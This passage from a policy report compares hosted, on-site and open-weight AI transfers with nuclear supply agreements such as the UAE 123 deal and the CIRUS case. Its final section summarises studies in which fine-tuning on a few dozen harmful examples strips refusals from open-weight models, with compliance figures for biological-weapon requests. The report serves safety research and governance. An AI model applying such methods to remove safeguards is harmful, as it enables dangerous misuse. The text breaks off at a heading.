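# Safety conditions a negotiated AI transfer can carry that an open-weight release cannot

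## What a controlled transfer is and what an AI bargain needs from it

In a controlled transfer of artificial intelligence (AI), a supplier, either a state or a company, lets named recipients use an AI model on agreed terms. The supplier keeps some control over the model afterwards and may forbid certain uses, check who the users are, watch for abuse, fix faults and end access. The main alternative is to publish the model for anyone to download, which spreads it more widely but leaves the supplier with almost no control. The choice matters internationally because the companies that build the most advanced models are based in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and some researchers have proposed that these countries share access with others in return for commitments on safety. Whether such an exchange could work depends a good deal on which terms a transfer can carry and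 what happens when a recipient does not want to keep them.

### Weights and who holds them

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of data. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, but it can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

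The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey produced with the help of over 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their code and data. Three broad forms of access matter for transfers between states.

Under hosted access, the weights stay on the supplier's computers, and the recipient sends requests over a network through a chat application or a programming interface (API). The recipient can use the model without getting the information needed to rebuild it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

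On-site deployment puts a copy of the weights in the recipient's own data centre, behind the supplier's technical or contractual locks. Google announced such a service for its Gemini models in April 2025 (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The "air-gapped" version is fully disconnected and runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, with Google managing the software. The connection makes a large difference to safety conditions, because Google can send a correction to a connected site but somebody has to carry it into a disconnected one.

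The main technical lock is confidential computing, in which the chips keep data encrypted while they work on it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the Intel and Nvidia versions protect the weights in the processor, in the AI chip's memory and on the links between them, so the operator of a site can run a model but cannot read or alter it. *CloakLM* (2026) says that confidential computing protects data in motion but does not stop an attacker from reconstructing a model from weights already in the chip's memory, and it proposes scattering the weights across that memory. This disagreement about how safe the memory is is serious for an on-site deployment, because the recipient owns the building. A state that held the machines and had months to work on them would be a severe test of either design.

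In an open-weight release, the developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, run, change and share them. People often call such models open source, though most developers withhold the training code and data.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The supplier | The supplier; the recipient only where the supplier offers fine-tuning | The supplier, at once |
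| On-site deployment, connected | The recipient, behind the supplier's locks | The supplier, through managed updates | The recipient; the supplier too, if the software or licence allows it |
| On-site deployment, disconnected | The recipient, behind the supplier's locks | The supplier, but only with the recipient's cooperation | The recipient; the supplier only through something like an expiring key |
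| Open-weight release | Everyone with a copy | Everyone with a copy | Each holder for their own copy, and nobody for all of them |

### Irreversibility and the case for open weights

Bengio and colleagues are categorical about the last row of the table: "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, which deters many casual abusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt a corrected version, whereas a company that hosts its model can fix a fault for all users at once.

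Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer's pre-release test covers only the model tested. Other people then fine-tune that model, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to tools, and the original test covers none of the resulting models. Nobody has to check these derivatives before using them, so the models in use differ more from the one that passed with every generation.

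But open-weight release has benefits that a controlled transfer has trouble matching. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and Bengio and colleagues regard published weights as critical for people in poorer regions to take part in AI development. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines and keep sensitive data local, and outside researchers can examine it for flaws. Toh and Jain, who want the most capable models kept off the open market, still credit open weights with reducing dependence on a few providers and spreading economic value beyond established firms.

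*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) takes the argument furthest. It cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the graphics processors that AI runs on. For most other countries, downloading a model trained by someone else is one of the few ways to get AI capacity of their own. If suppliers restrict downloads and offer nothing in their place, Gomes expects demand to move to smuggled chips, informal use and unsupervised providers, leaving governments able to see less without being much safer. This is a strong argument against simply refusing to share, but a weaker one against controlled transfer, because Gomes also thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep a larger share of activity where someone can audit it. Gomes would still prefer open weights combined with controls built into the chips.

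A model hosted by its supplier can still be misused or stolen. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past AI systems' safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, at a high rate. Thieves could also take the weights, which would undo a controlled transfer as completely as publishing them would. There was no confirmed public case of this as of December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

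### Five conditions and where each one acts

Shevlane divides a supplier's controls into those that govern how a model is used and those that stop the user from modifying or reproducing it. The second kind protects the first, since a rule built into a model is little use if the user can train it away. Five conditions of these kinds recur in actual and proposed transfers.

In customer verification, the supplier checks who is asking for access and turns some applicants away before the model receives any request from them. This can replace technical work that would be clumsy or impossible. In Shevlane's example, a developer who does not want a model used for medical diagnosis could vet users instead of removing every medical text from the training data.

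Use restrictions apply to individual requests. A contract or policy lists the forbidden purposes, and the supplier enforces it by training the model to refuse such requests or by using a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. When OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 models through an API, it treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged a middle group, including social media posts, case by case.

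Monitoring also works on requests, but over time, so a supplier can notice a pattern across many requests that each look harmless. It requires that records of use reach the supplier. Shevlane notes that a developer cannot directly watch what a user does with a local copy.

Patching means that the supplier corrects a fault found after release, either in the model or in the safeguards around it. Recall means ending access to a model already in use. With hosted access, the supplier can close an account or switch off the service. With on-site deployment, it might use a licence key that expires, which Shevlane thinks is possible but less secure than the hosted equivalent.

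The conditions depend on one another. A supplier that monitors customers it has not verified may detect abuse without knowing who is responsible, and if it then recalls the access, the same person can return under another name. Patching also depends on someone noticing the fault, often through monitoring.

A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps limited forms of some of these controls. It can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, as Meta does with its Llama models, ask for a name before the first download, and publish a corrected version next to the faulty one. It cannot monitor use or recall the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary on the spectrum of access at the point where the weights become public, because until then the developer can still update filters, revoke access, watch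 usage or shut the system down.

### What states would exchange

An AI bargain is an international agreement in which states accept limits on AI in return for access to AI or its benefits. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has examined why states might want one. Its full study, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), identifies three kinds of motive. The first is economic, because without deliberate effort the gains from AI may reach poorer countries late or hardly at all. The second is technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical and applies mostly to the leading AI states, which might share benefits to draw other countries into safety standards, make losing an AI race less frightening,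 spread defensive tools such as those for cybersecurity, or strengthen ties with partners.

Dennis and colleagues count open models among the ways of sharing access, along with applications and APIs. That is reasonable for growth and self-determination, which an open-weight release may well serve better than a hosted service. But an open-weight release fails to draw countries into safety standards. Dennis and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which all states may gain if all keep common standards, but a single state may gain more by ignoring them. Making access depend on taking part changes that incentive, and several proposals modelled on nuclear supply agreements rest on this idea. Published weights cannot change it, because a state can download them whether or not it accepts the standards.

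The inducement is also limited, because a recipient that broke its word would lose only the advantage of the supplied model over the best one it could get without the supplier. If that advantage is small, the burden of even modest commitments may outweigh the benefit of access.

Sharing can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues point to models of competition in which giving a lagging state certain technologies narrows its gap with the leader and tempts it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Hosted access should carry less of this risk than a transfer of weights, although a recipient can learn a good deal from a model's answers.

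Recipients have their own reasons for caution. Dennis and colleagues note that a supplier might renege, which could leave a country that had planned around the promised benefits more vulnerable than before. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance from a June 2026 workshop, considers an American offer of assured access in exchange for safety and security commitments and finds serious obstacles. Many governments do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner, and some have nothing it particularly wants. Commitments about catastrophic risk also have limited appeal where jobs and development come first.

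The first of these worries grew that same month, when the American government decided to cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful models. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports European politicians' alarm at a foreign "kill switch". It also quotes the view of Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab that unilateral control may raise American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Cloud companies had already begun to sell services meant to reassure customers about such cutoffs. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) records that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud arm have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, but concludes that such offerings often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the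 supplier. The power to recall a model is thus worth most to the supplier when the recipient most wants that power removed.

### Three aims and three questions

Suppliers attach conditions for different reasons, and a condition that serves one purpose well may do nothing for another. The division below is meant to sort the evidence from the later cases and does not come from a published framework.

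One aim is to prevent third-party misuse, meaning harmful use by someone outside the agreement, such as a criminal or terrorist group. The supplier and the recipient government will usually both want to prevent this. A second aim is to prevent diversion, in which the recipient itself uses the model for a purpose the agreement forbids, such as weapons work or training a rival model on the supplied model's answers. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of requests to guard against that kind of training. The third aim is to keep leverage, the supplier's power to make continued access depend on the recipient keeping its commitments.

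A disconnected on-site deployment can serve one of these aims well and another poorly. It may protect very well against outside criminals, who cannot reach it over any network. It protects weakly against diversion, because the supplier cannot see what happens inside, and it gives the supplier leverage only to the extent that the recipient needs the next version or a new key.

One test of each condition is whether it holds against a recipient who wants to break it. A contract clause and a classifier on the supplier's own servers may forbid the same use, but the recipient can ignore the clause, while it has to defeat the classifier. A second test is whether the supplier would detect a breach. If it would not, it would not know when to carry out a threat to withdraw access, even if it had the power to do so.

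Refusing or withdrawing access also has less effect when an equivalent model is freely available, because a criminal whom the supplier turns away can download that model and a recipient that loses access loses little. Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, and the gap has been smaller on some dangerous subjects. Zhang cites OpenAI's own tests from August 2025, in which its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The Stanford memo, however, separates uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need the most advanced models, and a supplier can expect leverage only over the latter.

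Risk analysts use a related concept called marginal risk, which is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Bengio and colleagues caution that it is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount, can together raise the total risk substantially. A supplier who drops a condition because something similar is already on the internet may be right that this one model adds little risk, but may still be contributing to a larger cumulative increase.

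## Nuclear supply agreements and the AI proposals modelled on them

States have previously exchanged access to a dangerous technology for limits on its use, most extensively in civil nuclear power. A power reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. A state that separates this plutonium from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing, can use it to build a bomb. Enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily, can produce reactor fuel and, at higher levels, bomb material. Since the 1950s, supplier states have attached conditions to the reactors and fuel they provide, and several proposals for an AI bargain draw on these arrangements.

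### The conditions in a section 123 agreement

American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has concluded a cooperation agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement does not commit the United States to ship anything. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026) explains that each export then needs its own licence or other authorisation, so the United States decides on each shipment separately.

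Title 42 of the U.S. Code sets out nine requirements for a nuclear supply agreement. A recipient without nuclear weapons must promise not to use anything supplied for a nuclear explosive, for research on one or for any other military purpose. It needs American consent before transferring the material to another country, enriching it or reprocessing it, and the United States must approve in advance any place where the recipient stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The recipient must also keep the material physically secure.

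The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, carries out inspections. Nuclear lawyers call its accounting checks and site visits "safeguards", a different meaning from safeguards on an AI model. The IAEA must be able to inspect all the recipient's peaceful nuclear activities, including any that use nothing supplied by the United States. If the recipient explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied, along with any plutonium made from it.

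These terms go further than those of an ordinary sale. Plutonium from an American-supplied reactor carries the same restrictions as the fuel that went in, and a plant built with sensitive American know-how is subject to all nine requirements. The recipient must accept inspection for as long as it controls the material, even after the agreement ends. A separate provision requires the United States to stop nuclear exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state that tests a nuclear device or materially violates its inspection agreement, although the President can waive the cut-off on national security grounds.

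The agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which President Obama sent to Congress in May 2009, is stricter than the statute. The White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) bars the UAE from having any enrichment or reprocessing plant on its territory. It also required the UAE to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the first export licence. The protocol lets the IAEA look for nuclear activities a government has not declared, whereas ordinary inspections cover only declared ones.

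A less famous clause limits quantity. Apart from small samples, the United States may supply the UAE only with low-enriched uranium, and no more than both sides agree the UAE needs for purposes such as loading its reactors and running them without interruption. The UAE therefore cannot build up a large stock of American fuel and then ignore its promises. If it materially breaks the main conditions, the United States may stop cooperating, demand everything back and end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

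An American official once called the UAE terms "the gold standard", but later agreements have not matched them. Kerr and Nikitin record that the Obama administration decided in 2013 not to demand an enrichment ban from every partner, and that Vietnam's 2014 agreement has only a statement of intent in its preamble. The agreement with Saudi Arabia that President Trump sent to Congress in August 2026 is looser still. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), it does not require an Additional Protocol and could allow enrichment up to 20 percent in Saudi Arabia. The association campaigns for tighter controls and opposes the deal, but the more neutral account in AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) agrees on both points. It adds that enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial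 sense, and that the agreement is expected to enter into force in December 2026.

The Saudi terms may also loosen the Emirati ones. Obama's message to Congress describes an assurance that the UAE's terms will be no less favourable than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If Saudi Arabia is allowed to enrich uranium, the UAE has grounds to ask for the same permission. A supplier that relaxes its conditions to win one sale can therefore weaken the conditions it has already secured from other buyers.

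### CIRUS and the 1974 test

The strictest requirements date from 1978 and were strongly influenced by one research reactor. In April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a reactor of its NRX design as foreign aid. According to a catalogue summary of the agreement, *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of designing, manufacturing and supervising the installation of the reactor and would train the staff, while India would provide the site, the local labour and materials. The reactor cost about $17 million, of which Canada paid $9.5 million, according to the Canadian campaign group CCNR (1996).

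The CIRUS (Canada-India-Reactor-United States) reactor started up in July 1960. The United States supplied its heavy water, which slows the neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Reactors of this type are very efficient at making plutonium.

India promised Canada that it would use the reactor "and any products resulting from its use" (quoted by Abraham and Ramana), which included the plutonium, for peaceful purposes only. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable (Schneider, 1974), describes a promise to the United States that limited the heavy water to research into atomic energy and its use for peaceful purposes. Neither promise settled whether an explosion could be peaceful, which was a real question at the time because engineers in several countries hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours.

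There was also very little inspection. The IAEA did not exist until 1957. In a declassified American memo published by the National Security Archive, a caller explains that the parties negotiated the original agreement before anyone stressed safeguards, and that because it contained none, Canada had been unable to put them into a supplementary agreement. Other accounts describe the safeguards as "minimal" or "lax", and Canadian inspectors did visit. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), citing declassified documents, reports that in June 1968 some of these inspectors came away unsettled by data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device.

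So the suppliers had some warning. India insisted that it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosives. In 1970 the United States told India in a note that it would not regard explosives made with CIRUS plutonium as peaceful, whatever their purpose. India did not accept this reading. Schneider's cable also cites a 1972 opinion of Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board that enough material for a first device could easily be diverted and passed off as scrap or processing losses.

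On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium extracted from CIRUS fuel rods, and called the test a "peaceful" nuclear explosion (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). According to the Carnegie account, India cheated and now admits it was testing a weapon design. In a more cautious cable written on the day of the test, Schneider noted that Indian officials had publicly spoken only of studying peaceful explosions, and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." India had made a vague promise and acted on its own reading of it, after the United States had objected to that reading.

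Canada responded by ending all nuclear cooperation, but it could not stop the reactor. The 1956 agreement had allowed the fuel to come from either Canada or India, so India could run the reactor without Canadian uranium. CIRUS operated until 2010, and Arms Control Wonk (2005) describes it as the main source of plutonium for India's weapons until a larger reactor opened in the 1980s. In this respect the transfer was closer to publishing a model's weights than to hosting the model, because once India had the reactor and could make its own fuel, Canada could not undo the transfer by withdrawing.

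Suppliers changed their terms after that. In the United States, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required recipients to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities as a condition of supply, gave Congress a say over export licences and required exports to stop after a nuclear test. Leventhal (2005), in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, said the law would not have existed without CIRUS. Leventhal was arguing against a new deal with India and had reason to stress the link, but the law's provisions closely match the gaps in the 1956 agreements. Supplier states also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export rules, so that a buyer refused by one could not simply turn to another.

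The pressure on India eventually eased. In 2006, about 30 years after India's test led to the rules, Congress exempted nuclear cooperation with India from some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements, and an agreement followed in 2008. Kerr and Nikitin note that the agreement even gives India consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, provided it does so in a new national facility under IAEA inspection.

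### Does civilian aid lead to weapons programmes?

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test statistically whether countries that received more civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes or acquire weapons. They were, especially if they also faced military threats. The pattern extended to aid that looks harmless, such as training scientists. Fuhrmann also noted that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were the only countries to begin weapons programmes without civilian aid, and that they did so before such aid was available.

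That last comparison is weaker evidence against the agreements than it sounds. Civilian agreements became so common that almost any country with nuclear ambitions would have signed one, whether or not it affected the country's decision to seek weapons. There were also far more agreements than weapons programmes, so most of the aid cannot have led to a programme, and the risk could still be small even if aid increased it by a large proportion.

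Critics, including Christoph Bluth and Matthew Kroenig, disputed Fuhrmann's reading in a 2010 exchange in the journal *International Security*. The hardest problem is that causation may run the other way. A government that already wants the option of a bomb has good reason to acquire reactors and trained physicists, so its wish for weapons may explain its agreements. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) attributed the danger to a narrower class of transfers, such as help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that from 1954 to 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons.

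Miller argues that an energy programme adds to a country's technical ability but also draws foreign scrutiny and makes sanctions more painful, because a country that depends on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose. If that is right, civilian aid is safest when the recipient continues to depend on the supplier. Hosted access to an AI model would maintain that dependence, while a downloaded model would add to the recipient's ability without creating any. Kroenig's result suggests a different precaution, which is to share widely but withhold the few capabilities that contribute most to weapons.

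### What the AI proposals ask of recipients

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. In O'Keefe's sketch, a coalition probably led by the United States would regulate advanced AI at home, share the benefits among its members and work together to stop harmful capabilities from spreading. To receive the benefits, a state would have to accept safety regulation and non-proliferation commitments, and the benefits would partly compensate it for that burden. Such a coalition could hardly let its members' companies decide for themselves whether to publish weights, since a single release of a dangerous model would give outsiders the capability without the obligations.

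Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, are more tentative about the exchange. They propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would develop advanced AI systems or obtain access to them for countries that would otherwise go without. They compare it to Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, and to the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium. The two models handle distribution differently, since Gavi tries to get vaccines to as many people as possible while the fuel bank keeps its uranium under guard.

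The paper recognises this difficulty, warning that useful systems may be hard to distribute widely because general AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve harmless and harmful ends. It refers to "safe forms of access" and describes using access to draw states into a governance regime as a more speculative idea. Published weights would suit the Collaborative's development aims, at least for models without dangerous capabilities, but they would give states no incentive to join.

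*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit-sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology together with the skills to use it, and preventing the proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere outside the rich world would need before they could take part. The second and third pillars conflict when a model is both useful and dangerous. Releasing such a model's weights openly would serve technology transfer very well but defeat the non-proliferation pillar as soon as they were published. A hosted service can satisfy both pillars, though it transfers much less technology.

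The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards such systems while letting people keep using current ones. One benefit that might attract other countries is access to AI infrastructure "for allowed use". In return, members would give up large-scale training and certain kinds of research, and let inspectors monitor their AI chips.

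Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs that use more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs could go ahead freely. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and sanctions if those controls failed.

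These limits would still let people run and fine-tune many models whose weights are already public. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Fine-tuning would also fall well below the threshold for approval. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a short piece of text), so fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^22. A group could remove the refusals from a published model on unmonitored machines without coming near either threshold. Scher and colleagues may find this tolerable, since their main concern is the creation of far more capable systems, but the agreement's controls on chips would do little about third-party misuse of models already in circulation.

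As a side effect, however, the halt would help suppliers. If no one could train a larger model, the gap between the best hosted models and the best published ones would close more slowly, and access to the hosted models would remain a valuable inducement for longer. Better methods and fine-tuning could still narrow the gap, and a single leak or release could remove it.

### How far the analogy carries

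How useful nuclear precedents are for AI depends on the form of access. Reactors use up a physical stock of fuel, whereas model weights can be run indefinitely and copied at almost no cost.

| Nuclear condition | Closest match with a hosted model | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel runs out, so the recipient has to ask for more | Every request needs the supplier's computers | The model never runs out |
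| Inspectors account for the material | The supplier can log every request | Nobody can count the copies |
| No retransfer without consent | The recipient can share an account, but not the model | Any holder can pass on a copy |
| No enrichment or reprocessing without consent | The supplier chooses whether to offer fine-tuning | Any holder can fine-tune |
| Return of supplied items after a breach | The supplier ends access | Nobody can recover all the copies |

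An on-site deployment falls between the two. An expiring licence key would recreate the need for resupply, provided the recipient could not bypass it, and a promise to delete the weights would replace the right of return. That promise is a weaker safeguard, because returning a fuel rod means giving it up, while a recipient could delete one copy of a model in front of an inspector and keep another.

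Even for hosted models, the comparison with nuclear supply is imperfect, because a recipient can train a rival model on the answers. Nuclear law addresses a similar problem by giving the supplier rights over whatever a supplied reactor produces, and the UAE agreement includes a formula for mixed material. If the UAE makes plutonium with a mixture of American and other nuclear material in equipment the United States did not supply, American consent rights cover a share of the plutonium equal to the American share of the material. This works because inspectors can measure the mass of plutonium. If a company trained a rival model partly on a hosted model's answers, there would be no comparable quantity to divide, and the supplier might struggle to prove that its answers were used.

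A breach is also harder to recognise. The United States gains the right to demand return after an event, such as a nuclear explosion or the end of inspections, that other governments are likely to notice. An AI bargain would forbid uses of the supplied model such as weapons research or cyberattacks, which can look like ordinary chemistry or programming until late in the process. Judging by CIRUS, definitions matter as much as detection. The UAE agreement states that supplying electricity to a military base from a power network is not a military purpose, the kind of question the 1956 pledges left open. A general-purpose model would raise many more such questions. A defence ministry might use one to translate letters, plan supply routes or choose targets, and under a clause that only required "peaceful purposes", the parties could dispute whether each of these was allowed.

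Chips fit the nuclear model better than weights do because chips are scarce physical objects that an inspector can count. Scher and colleagues base most of their verification on chips. Conditions on chips would restrict what a state could train or run at scale, but not what it did with a downloaded model on a small machine.

Hosted access gives a supplier more immediate power than nuclear fuel does, because the supplier can cut off a country within minutes. A power reactor typically runs for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, which leaves time for talks after a dispute begins. A fast cutoff is useful when a country has seriously broken its commitments, but it also makes the country more vulnerable to a mistaken or political decision.

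Nuclear agreements contain some protection against this. In its agreement with the UAE, the United States promises to try to ensure a reliable supply of fuel. If it demands equipment back, it must pay a fair market price. If a breach was accidental and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give it reasonable time to do so. An AI agreement could copy these terms with little change, for instance by requiring the supplier to give notice before a cut-off, except in an emergency, or to refund prepaid access.

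Written terms do not remove the risk entirely. The text of the Saudi agreement does not make it conditional on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states established relations with Israel. AGSI reports that Trump nonetheless insisted, while the agreement was on its way to Congress, that it would take effect only if Saudi Arabia joined.

The fuel bank offers stronger reassurance, because the IAEA can sell a country fuel when its normal supply has failed for reasons unrelated to the country's conduct. The Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe could do something similar by hosting a model and continuing to serve any country that had kept its commitments, even if the original supplier objected. It would have to hold the weights, so the supplier would have to trust it to guard them and would lose the power to cut off a country on its own.

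## Fine-tuning experiments on the safeguards of published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the inspections, controlled resupply and rights of return that nuclear suppliers rely on. The only conditions that reach the user are a licence and whatever behaviour the developer trained into the weights, mainly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well this tendency survives once other people hold the weights, and how dangerous the models are without it.

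### Why refusals come off and knowledge stays

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens and acquires nearly all of its knowledge. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it to behave as an assistant and refuse certain requests. Post-training mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge, so a model that refuses to discuss a pathogen can still hold everything it learned about that pathogen in pretraining.

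*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. Refusals are therefore fairly cheap to add, and anyone with the weights can remove them just as cheaply. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1 percent for less than $200.

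### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured what a model offers a malicious user before and after someone strips its safeguards. Their score, which they call effective dangerous capability, multiplies two numbers:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions on hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly, and compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that it agrees to help with. A model that refuses every request scores zero, however much it knows. The safety gap is the score after the safeguards are removed minus the score before.

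A hypothetical model that answers 70 percent of the hazardous questions correctly and complies with 10 percent of harmful requests scores 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95 percent without changing accuracy, the score rises to 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, making the model more than nine times as dangerous on this measure. The safety gap is the difference between the two scores, 0.595.

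Dombrowski and colleagues measured accuracy with a public test of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a refusal could not hide its knowledge. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 new harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had another AI model judge whether each reply complied. They then fine-tuned each model on just 51 examples, each pairing a harmful request with a compliant reply, and measured again.

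The biology results for Meta's Llama 3 family are below. The last two columns multiply the study's rounded figures.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Score, before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01, 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02, 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.53 | 0.53 |
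| 70 billion | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15, 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03, 0.68 | 0.65 |

Fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy at any model size, which is good evidence that the safeguards had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the scores before and after fine-tuning widens as models grow. This is broadly right, but the 70-billion-parameter model has a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because it refused less to begin with. Only the score after fine-tuning rises with every increase in model size.

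The gap alone can mislead, because a small one may mean that a model had weak safeguards to begin with. In the study's other family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the two smallest models complied with about three-quarters of the biological requests before the harmful fine-tuning, and the smallest scored lower afterward. Someone deciding whether to publish weights should look mainly at the score after the safeguards are removed, since a determined user will remove them.

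The score is also a rough proxy. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology questions, which makes the smallest Llama's 57 percent much less impressive. Dombrowski and colleagues add that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless substitutes, so the score could overstate the danger. The before-and-after comparison is more reliable than the absolute numbers because the same flaws affect both measurements.

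People can also remove safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, which matters for transfers between states. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest Llama model on 50 conversations containing only safe replies, its compliance with biological requests still rose from 3 to 60 percent. A health ministry that adapted a published model to local records could make it unsafe without intending to or noticing.

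Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter Llama model on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, half the number that anyone could keep outside a monitored site under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. Fine-tuning made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, but the larger ones declined least. On harmless trivia questions, the quality of the smallest Llama's answers fell from 80 to 58 percent, while the largest's fell only from 97 to 92 percent.

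### Altered models in circulation

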